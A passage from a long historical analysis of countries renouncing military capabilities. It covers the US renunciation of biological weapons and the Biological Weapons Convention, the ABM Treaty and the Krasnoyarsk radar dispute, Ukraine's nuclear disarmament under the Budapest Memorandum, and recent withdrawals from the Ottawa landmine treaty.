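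By Meselson's account, the military arguments in his paper made no difference, and Nixon cared about a section on the president's credibility. It quoted a journalist who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism?" In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins however they were made. This rule was also easier to apply, since it would be hard to tell whether a chemist or a bacterium had made a toxin found on a battlefield. Meselson had made the same point to the Senate by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought countries could agree on "no gas" because it was simple, whereas a rule allowing some gas in some circumstances would lead to endless argument.

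### Destroying the stocks

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the stocks. It would cut biological research to about $10 million a year and hand the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, wanted to publicize the destruction so that the rest of the world would believe it.

In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small collection of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order to destroy them, including 100 grams of anthrax, smallpox virus and botulinum. According to Wampler, the collection could have sickened or killed millions of people. The CIA had earlier stockpiled such agents to assassinate foreign leaders, notably Fidel Castro. The collection could not replace an arsenal, but a foreign government that learned of it could reasonably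 doubt that the United States had kept the rest of its promise.

### The treaty and the Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use in war. The convention's limits depend largely on purpose, so a country may keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that it can justify for protection or other peaceful ends. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

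After signing the treaty, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian medical and pharmaceutical work. Its real purpose was to develop biological weapons, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people. The army also ran its own laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been, and in 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind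 of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union does not seem to have believed that the United States had given up biological weapons. Wampler lists several reasons for suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had said that spreading brucellosis, a bacterial disease, over the Soviet Union could stop its army from conquering Western Europe. Nixon still allowed defensive research, which left room for studying attack. The CIA's secret collection then came to light in 1975, but Biopreparat had already begun work, so the discovery can help to explain only why the Soviet programme continued.

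### Did the United States lose anything?

The United States arguably lost nothing, because its nuclear weapons threatened the Soviet Union with destruction throughout this period. The Soviet programme was also secret, and a government can't intimidate a rival with a weapon it denies having. An American germ arsenal wouldn't have given much protection against a Soviet one either. The 1969 review had concluded that retaliating with germs would be slow and would probably achieve no military objective. If the attack were covert, Americans might not know whom to retaliate against.

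Nixon's promise that intelligence would prevent surprise proved badly wrong. The first annual review of the new policy, in 1971, called intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate, and it took almost two decades more for a defector to confirm how large the Soviet programme was. In 1970 Laird had planned to halve spending on biological research, although even supporters of abstention wanted enough research to guard against technological surprise. If the Soviet Union had used biological weapons on a limited scale, an American president might have had to choose between a nuclear reply and a weak one. This argument helped save the chemical arsenal in 1969.

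The first case is stronger, at least for a country with nuclear weapons. Most of the danger came from the Soviet programme, and Americans would have faced it even if their own army had kept its anthrax. In the previous section's model, this was an extra harm from the rival's weapon, which abstaining did not cause. A larger American programme might even have encouraged Soviet scientists to ask for more money. The intelligence failure is harder to excuse, but the government could have spent more on monitoring the Soviet Union and on vaccines without making any weapons.

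Renunciation may also discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons, though nobody can measure this benefit. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that these weapons have not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. Meselson told Statecraft that the limiting factor in their spread is the decision to have them. If so, a superpower may influence that decision by calling the weapons useless and destroying its own, though the American example plainly didn't discourage Moscow.

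### Defensive research

A scientist who wants to protect soldiers against anthrax has to know how an enemy might spread it, and may have to make some. Officials saw this difficulty before Nixon made his decision. In October 1969 the committee overseeing the review asked for it to clarify the difference between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019). The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order that followed, limited American research to defence but still allowed work on "those offensive aspects" of germs that scientists needed to understand to plan a defence. In July 1970 a member of Kissinger's staff told him that the government, Kissinger included, had no clear understanding of whether it needed secret biological research.

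The dispute became public in September 2001, when *New York Times* journalists described secret American experiments under Presidents Clinton and Bush, including a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier strain of anthrax. Some officials worried that the work might violate the convention. Its defenders could reply that the United States had to know what an enemy might make. Both sides could appeal to the treaty, because whether the work was allowed depended on its purpose, which outsiders could not see. A rival government would have had little reason to believe the Pentagon's account of that purpose, just as Washington had not believed the Soviet story about contaminated meat.

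Defensive work can also be dangerous in itself. Weeks after those reports, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Wampler cites federal scientists who found the powder virtually indistinguishable, in critical technical respects, from the anthrax the old American programme had made. The Federal Bureau of Investigation later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before he could stand trial.

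### The talks on verification

In the 1990s countries began negotiating a protocol to add compliance checks to the convention. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. It doubted that the checks could detect cheating and feared that they would expose American defensive research and companies' confidential information. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking the companies, that factory visits would be bad for business. After the talks collapsed, Roy Vagelos, who ran the drug company Merck, told him that Merck would have welcomed inspectors in its factories, where there was little to hide, but would have kept them out of its research laboratories. Vagelos could not speak for the whole industry, and a weapons programme could be hidden in the kind of laboratories he wanted to keep closed to inspectors.

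Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's member countries set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026), but it can decide only by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

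By the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no country is bound by its agreement to a paragraph unless everyone accepts the whole report. The nearly finished passage on verification only lists what further discussions might cover, and doesn't create any inspections. The chairman asked that a review conference in 2027 be able to put some decisions into effect at once, because the one after that is not due until 2032.

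The group's final session opened in Geneva on December 7, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that advances in AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the process could collapse and leave the countries where they were in 2021.

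## The United States and the Soviet Union limit missile defence

Six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both governments had spent heavily on such defences. They gave up most of the technology together and went on competing in missiles, submarines and bombers. Neither country built a national missile defence during the thirty years the treaty lasted. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for two leading rivals giving up one capability while competing overall.

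### Why a shield can be a threat

A missile defence only destroys incoming warheads, but it is much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one facing a full attack. Each superpower deterred a nuclear attack mainly by threatening to retaliate with whatever missiles survived it. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has a defence that can stop 100. If the country launches all 1,000, the defence barely matters. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900, its defence can stop the remaining 100, and it escapes retaliation.

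American intelligence analysts reasoned this way about Soviet defences. In 1983 they estimated that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in stopping a full American attack, but would value defences against a "degraded" one, already weakened by a Soviet first strike (quoted in Podvig, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*). Soviet leaders drew the same conclusion about American defences.

A country that feared for its ability to retaliate could build more nuclear missiles, which was usually easier than stopping them. In the two-country model, the harm d of holding a missile defence therefore included the extra missiles that the rival would build in response. The loss l from being the only country without a defence was fairly small, because that country could still overwhelm its rival's defence.

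### What the treaty allowed

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, forbade each country to defend its whole territory or to provide a base for such a defence. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose to protect a field of silos in North Dakota, finished the defence site in 1975 and shut it down within months.

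The two countries also promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not give other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outward. Both countries could still do research. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to say what those events were.

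A hundred interceptors could do little against a superpower's arsenal, so secretly adding a few dozen more would have been pointless. Only a large violation would have been worth committing, and large violations are easier to detect.

The two countries restricted offensive weapons much less. An accompanying agreement capped the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and the State Department (1972) described it to Nixon as limited in scope and time. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands.

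### Watching from orbit

Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, without inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide forbidden work from it. A joint Standing Consultative Commission dealt with questions about compliance. Both countries were already flying the satellites, so accepting them revealed few new secrets and avoided the trade-off between checking and spying that Coe and Vaynman describe.

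The negotiators had also chosen to limit things a satellite could see. A factory could make interceptors out of sight, but the radars that guided them were the size of large buildings and took years to finish. If neither country could build such radars across its interior, each would have years of warning before the other had a nationwide defence. Large AI data centres are also visible from orbit, though satellite images can't show what they are computing.

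### Air defence or missile defence?

The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft. But a good anti-aircraft missile with a good radar may also be able to hit a warhead, especially a slower one from a shorter-range missile. The treaty therefore banned testing such equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase that its articles did not define.

In the 1980s the US government judged it "highly probable" that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by testing air-defence and missile-defence components together. In November 1985 Senator Steve Symms asked President Reagan to call it a violation without that qualification. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that, on a strict reading of the same terms, many planned American tests would also violate the treaty, and recommended updating it periodically as technology changed.

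After Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against them. The Clinton administration and Russia negotiated a boundary between such defences and those the treaty limited, based partly on the speed and range of the target missiles in tests. Spring (1997) objected in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* that the administration was altering the treaty without the Senate's consent. The new agreements never took effect.

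### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

An early-warning radar alerts a government to incoming missiles, which makes its threat to retaliate more credible. A battle-management radar tracks the warheads so that interceptors can hit them. The two can be very similar, so the treaty distinguished them by location. A radar on the border that faces outward detects approaching missiles well, but it is poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior, and an enemy can destroy it early in an attack.

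In July 1983 American analysts found a huge radar under construction at Abalakovo, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across Soviet territory. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Satellites had missed the early work, but the radar's exterior would not be complete until about 1986.

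The analysts also worked out the radar's purpose from how far it leaned back. Soviet early-warning radars leaned back by 20 degrees, battle-management radars near Moscow by 25, and a radar for guiding interceptors by 30. The one at Abalakovo leaned back by 20, the same as the early-warning radars. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the Defense Department still stressed that it might be an early step towards a nationwide defence, while CIA officials thought it could be for early warning.

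The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, and its location violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the Soviet government approved it in 1979 as part of a larger warning network and hoped to avoid trouble by calling it a space-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed anywhere. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had built it there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

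Soviet officials had known for years that the American complaint was correct. In a reference note, Katayev (1986), an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. In September 1987 the Soviet government let American members of Congress visit the site, where the delegation took more than 1,000 photographs. Construction stopped that October, but Moscow kept bargaining. It complained about an American radar in Greenland, and in 1988 it offered to dismantle its own radar if the United States would promise to observe the treaty for nine or ten more years. The Americans refused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone.

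In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed four years to sort out the facts. Hoffman (2010) doubts this in *The Glasnost tours*, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about the radar two years earlier. Demolition began in 1990. The Soviet Union gave up little by demolishing the radar. Podvig found that only one type of American missile could exploit the gap in radar coverage, and that it was unsuited to a disarming first strike.

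Satellites let the United States detect the violation years before the radar could have worked. The Soviet government admitted it only six years later, when its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a new treaty. The rule about location was more useful than a rule about purpose would have been, because nobody could dispute where the radar stood, whereas Americans could disagree about what it was for.

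### The "broad interpretation"

The United States meanwhile tried to loosen the treaty by reinterpreting it. In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative and nicknamed Star Wars. The programme was to include weapons in space, but the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, argued on television that this ban covered only the kinds of technology known in 1972. Under this "broad interpretation", the United States could test space-based lasers but not deploy them.

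Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that this would gut the treaty, and several European allies objected. The secretary of state, George Shultz, then promised to keep to the narrow reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. He gave up little by doing so, because a memo that the State Department has since published advised that the narrow reading was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme. Its author also wanted to preserve the legal case against the Krasnoyarsk radar.

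In support of the broad reading, the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that nobody could judge the new defences without testing them, and that the narrow reading was holding scientists back. But in 1987 Senator Sam Nunn published a scathing report on the legal opinion behind the broad reading. Abraham Sofaer, who wrote the opinion, conceded shortcomings in his review of the Senate's record but still defended his conclusion in a second study. By then, both countries had followed the narrow reading for 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

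### Why it lasted thirty years

Neither country knew how to build a missile defence that the other could not defeat. A Soviet commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of weapons using lasers or other beams were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers could also counter an American defence cheaply. They could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, rotate the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot, add decoys, or shoot at the defence's satellites. Each country therefore gave up something that would probably have failed.

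Both countries also continued their research, which shortened the time they would need to rebuild the capability. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved programmes to develop the technology for a multi-layered defence by 1995, in case it needed one. They included a mobile or relocatable system, and a mobile version would have broken the treaty once testing began. Most of the projects existed only on paper. In 1987 the government approved a second set of plans, for defeating American defences, and reserved some measures in case the United States left the treaty. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their own missiles. A country may find it easier to give up a capability if it has already planned how to respond if its rival stops abstaining.

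The talks in turn restrained the Soviet programme. Before launching a prototype laser satellite in May 1987, the Soviet authorities cancelled its experiments that resembled weapons tests, because these could have damaged their negotiating position. A software error then kept the satellite from reaching orbit.

### Why the United States left

By 2001 the balance that the treaty had protected was gone. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Washington no longer saw Russia as its main enemy. Missile defence technology had also improved. The American interceptors of the 1970s carried nuclear warheads, but in a 1999 test a newer one destroyed a mock warhead simply by hitting it. In 1998 North Korea, which the treaty did not bind, had fired a long-range rocket over Japan.

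A small defence is worth much more against a country with a few missiles than against one with thousands. The United States therefore had more to gain from a defence than before, though not because of anything Russia had done. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

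*The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021) calls the withdrawal "an epic mistake". The treaty allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, and Acton thinks these would have protected the United States about as well as the 44 it deployed in Alaska and California. The deployed system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved multiple incoming missiles or realistic decoys.

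Acton is persuasive about the interceptors' performance but less persuasive about the law. The treaty forbade a defence of the whole country, however few interceptors it used, so a North Dakota site meant to protect every state would have been open to challenge. It also banned tests of space-based interceptors, which the United States now wants to build. The United States could have tried harder to amend the treaty, but the existing text did not allow everything it wanted.

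### What Russia and China built

Russia's immediate response was mild. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defences. In 2018 he unveiled an intercontinental glider that manoeuvres through the atmosphere, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. In a speech quoted by the Cato Institute, he presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. CSIS's *Russia’s New Nuclear Weapons* also describes missile defence as the main reason for Russia's hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

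Podvig's archival work shows that Soviet designers had started the glider project by 1987 and tested the vehicle twice in 1990. The project stopped when the Soviet Union broke up and was revived by a test in about 2004, which Acton points out was two years after the treaty ended. So the withdrawal can't have been the glider's origin, but missile defence may well have been, because the designers had promoted the glider as a way to defeat Star Wars. The Heritage Foundation (2021) sees other motives too, including Russia's wish to raise its status and its long-standing reliance on nuclear forces. The withdrawal probably helped the glider's supporters get funding, and Russia might have built some of the other weapons anyway.

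China was never a party to the treaty but benefited from it, since even a modest American shield could blunt a small Chinese arsenal. China has since put several warheads on some of its long-range missiles, and in 2021 it twice tested a weapon that enters orbit before releasing a glider. In 2020 the American general responsible for defending North America judged that China wanted the weapons that survived an American first strike to be able to get through American defences. The treaty was meant to calm the fear that defences would stop such retaliation. But China's orbital tests came 19 years after the treaty ended, when China was far richer and had other reasons to expand its forces, such as the risk of a war over Taiwan. The case that withdrawal caused the build-up is therefore weaker for China than for Russia.

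### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, abandons the old policy of defending only against small attacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of carrying out the whole order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend $185 billion over 10 years. In September he described a more modest first stage, due by 2028, to protect against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. A second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035.

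The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. The fleet would have to be very large because satellites in low orbits keep moving, so only a few would be near a launch site at any moment (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

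Golden Dome may never reach its second stage. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports doubts about its future because of its cost, partisan disputes and its close association with Trump. In September the Senate's Republican leader suggested that Congress was unlikely to approve the next round of extra funding, but the programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Russian and Chinese planners can't safely wait to find out, because a new missile takes years to develop. In the 1980s Soviet engineers designed countermeasures to a shield that the United States never built, and Russia later deployed one of them, the glider.

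## Nuclear weapons and landmines on Russia's borders

The United States could give up biological weapons, and both superpowers could give up most missile defence, because each could still destroy the other with nuclear missiles. Russia's smaller neighbours have no comparable deterrent. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. By the end of 2012 Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had all renounced anti-personnel landmines. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, and the other five countries have taken back the right to use mines.

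### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) lists 176 intercontinental missiles able to carry 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,500 tactical warheads, meant for the battlefield. Russia had removed the tactical warheads by May 1992, so the argument was about the missiles and bombers.

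Ukrainian soldiers guarded these weapons, but Ukraine could not fire them. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would order a launch only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, found that even this veto was weak. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip consulting the other leaders in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, arranged to exchange codes with the general who commanded the missiles, but apparently no device would have stopped a launch order from Moscow, so Kravchuk depended on the general's loyalty. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

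Ukraine had announced before independence that it would not have nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and the diplomat who wrote the pledge thought a country could not be fully independent if Moscow controlled its weapons. But in 1992 Russian politicians began to question Ukraine's ownership of Crimea, and the two governments quarrelled over the Soviet fleet based there. Ukraine then claimed to own the weapons and asked for money and security guarantees in return for giving them up.

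### Could Ukraine have used them?

Experts at the time estimated that Ukraine would need 6 to 18 months to gain control of some of the missiles. It had more to work with than most countries that have built a bomb, including the factory that made its 46 SS-24 missiles and a company that designed guidance systems. But Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that the SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so European Russia was too close to target. The other 130 missiles, older SS-19s, could probably have reached Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and their service life ended in 1998. The bombers had the weakest locks, but a Russian attack could have destroyed them on their runways.

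The warheads were a bigger problem, because only Russia serviced them. Horbulin, who headed Ukraine's space agency at the time, recalls in *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine* that their warranties began to expire in 1993, that some started to heat up, and that no director of a large defence company wanted to keep the warheads. Shortly after independence, officers of the missile army spent a day with officials reviewing what an independent force would require. Ukraine would have had to replace the tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion but decays over time, and rely on old warheads that it had no site to test. The officers thought this would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

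Horbulin was defending a decision he had helped to make, and other evidence is more favourable to keeping the weapons. In 1993 his own agency estimated that a guidance system, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost about $3 billion. A study from that year, cited in *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018), found that Ukraine could enrich uranium within five to seven years. Ukraine could also have threatened to stop servicing the missiles it had built for Russia. It could therefore probably have put together a small force for a few years, but a lasting one only by building a weapons industry while its economy was collapsing.

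### The debate of 1993

The best-known argument for keeping the weapons is *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993). He thought war between Russia and Ukraine was likely because the two countries shared a long, open border and a bitter history, they disagreed over Crimea, and about 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine. He argued that Ukraine could not build an army able to stop Russia, which was about three times as powerful, and that no Western country would give it a meaningful guarantee. That left nuclear weapons, which would deter Russia because a Ukraine facing defeat might use them. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep them whatever Washington wanted, so American pressure would only isolate it and tempt Russia to attack.

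Some officials in the first Bush administration had similarly seen a nuclear Ukraine as a hedge against a resurgent Russia. James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, and nobody in the government chose to challenge him.

*Foreign Affairs* printed a reply in the same issue, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, by the Harvard scholar Miller (1993). Miller reduced the argument for the weapons to two claims, that they would keep the peace in the region and that they would protect Ukraine from Russia. He granted that both looked convincing at first glance but rejected the conclusion. Mearsheimer listed four premises that opponents of a nuclear Ukraine might rely on and tried to answer each.

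One objection to Ukraine keeping nuclear weapons was that other countries would copy it, weakening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mearsheimer replied that countries seek the bomb because they are afraid, and that a Russian conquest of Ukraine would frighten Poland and Germany much more than Ukrainian missiles would. Another objection was that Ukraine lacked the skill and stability to look after nuclear weapons. He answered that Ukrainians had held senior posts in the Soviet security establishment, and that nuclear weapons had played no part in the power struggles of four other nuclear states.

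Opponents also feared that Russia would attack before the weapons were ready. Mearsheimer supposed that a surprise strike destroyed every bomber and 90% of the missiles. That would leave 18 missiles with 128 warheads, and if 13 warheads reached Russian cities, they would devastate the country. But five of the 18 missiles would be SS-24s, which were unsuitable for hitting European Russia. The other missiles would carry 78 warheads, and if a tenth got through, they would hit about eight cities. That might still deter anyone. The weaker assumption is that Ukraine could launch the missiles at all. It could not have launched most of them during the 6 to 18 months when an attack would have been most tempting, and Russia knew better than anyone how the locks preventing launch worked.

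The last premise was that deterrence might fail and lead to nuclear war. Mearsheimer accepted this risk and called the choice a Faustian bargain, preferable only because a large conventional war seemed worse.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's parliament was interested in Mearsheimer's case. When a charity gave its members translations of both articles, they asked for 70 more copies of his and none of Miller's. Ukraine gave up the weapons anyway. In January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed that all the warheads would go to Russia. In return, Russia would supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel worth as much as the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for dismantling missiles and silos. The last warhead had left by June 1996. By the end of the decade Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid.

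In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), signed in Budapest on December 5, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the United Nations Security Council to help if Ukraine was attacked with nuclear weapons, although Russia has a veto there. The parties would consult if anyone questioned whether the promises were being kept, but nobody promised to defend Ukraine.

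That omission was deliberate. Pifer writes that American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies, and because they did not want a treaty that needed the Senate's approval. Baker had agreed to the assurances only because they repeated promises the United States had already made. But the Russian and Ukrainian versions, which are equally valid, use the word for "guarantees". Budjeryn's *Looking Back* quotes Ukraine's new president, Leonid Kuchma, as saying after the signing that if Russia went into Crimea, no one would "even raise an eyebrow".

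Russian troops without insignia took over Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations for the first time in 20 years, and the Russian foreign minister refused to take part. Russia annexed Crimea, sent troops into eastern Ukraine and, in February 2022, invaded the whole country. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, noted during the Crimean crisis that the Budapest memorandum was a political document with no way to enforce it. The United States and Britain gave Ukraine weapons and money, which was more than they had promised, but did not send troops to fight.

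### Who was right?

Mearsheimer was right that Russia would attack Ukraine and that the West would not commit itself in advance to defending it. He was wrong that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons, which it agreed within months of his article to hand over. He also underrated Ukraine's army, which drove the Russians back from Kyiv in 2022 with the help of Western arms. But the army had not deterred the invasion, and he thought only nuclear weapons could do that.

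His opponents' predictions are harder to check because Ukraine took their advice. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which would probably have been harder if Ukraine had just become a nuclear power. Nobody can know whether Russia would have struck first, or whether a nuclear Ukraine would have been safe in 2014. By then the inherited warheads would have been useless without an industry to replace them. Without the memorandum, Ukraine would have faced twenty years of expensive work, probably under sanctions, to keep a working arsenal, and Russia would have been most tempted to attack at the start.

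Sinovets and Budjeryn doubt that Ukraine's leaders thought of the weapons as a deterrent. They found only one prominent advocate, a former missile general, and he wanted to run the force jointly with Russia. Kravchuk worried about being the one who would have to order a launch. Budjeryn and Sinovets think Ukraine also wanted the West to accept it as a respectable European state. Support among Ukrainians for regaining nuclear weapons later rose to 49% in 2014, from an earlier high of 33% in 1994.

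AFSA's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* finds that most outside experts don't fully support the view that Ukraine should have kept its arsenal, and mostly think the memorandum was worth a try. A better criticism is that Ukraine neglected the substitutes it could control. Horbulin says South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons at about the same time, re-equipped its forces with the latest technology while Ukraine fell behind. In the earlier two-country model, Ukraine's loss from being the only one without the capability was very large, and promises did little to reduce it. One of the three countries giving the promises was the likely attacker, and the other two had carefully avoided saying what they would do if it attacked.

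Just Security describes Ukrainians as highly reluctant to accept any peace with Russia that rests on another Budapest Memorandum. The usual proposal for a firmer guarantee is membership of NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Lawfare notes that some observers doubt even this protection, because it may depend on an American president's willingness to use nuclear weapons for an ally. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states already have NATO's promise, but in 2025 they decided it was not enough protection for them to keep forgoing anti-personnel landmines.

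### The treaty against landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or touches them. They are cheap, slow down attacking infantry, and make it harder to clear the larger mines that stop tanks. Most of the people they kill and injure are civilians, many of them long after the fighting, because the mines stay in the ground.

In the 1990s a coalition of charities, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, persuaded many governments that this harm outweighed the military benefit. Canada invited willing countries to write a treaty outside the usual disarmament talks, where one government could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. The Ottawa Treaty bans members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, but they may keep anti-vehicle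 mines. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and campaigners in the talks on autonomous weapons have used the treaty as a model.

The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where mines help protect the South from a large army close to its capital, and another for the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty. China and Russia said they needed mines to defend their long land borders. Both accepted a weaker 1996 agreement that restricts how armies use mines. India, Pakistan and both Koreas also did not join the treaty.

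The treaty's supporters hoped the stigma would restrain these countries too. It seems to have had some effect on the United States, which has used hardly any anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But American policy has changed with the president. Obama limited use of the mines to Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

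Members therefore go without mines while several of the strongest armies keep them. Canada loses almost nothing by this. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had long planned to defend it with mines, so it joined the treaty only in 2012, later than every other EU member except Poland. It then destroyed about a million mines.

### Five countries leave

On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland's government said two weeks later that it also planned to leave.

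| Country | Joined | Parliament's vote to leave | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | April 16, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | May 8, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 4, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | June 19, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
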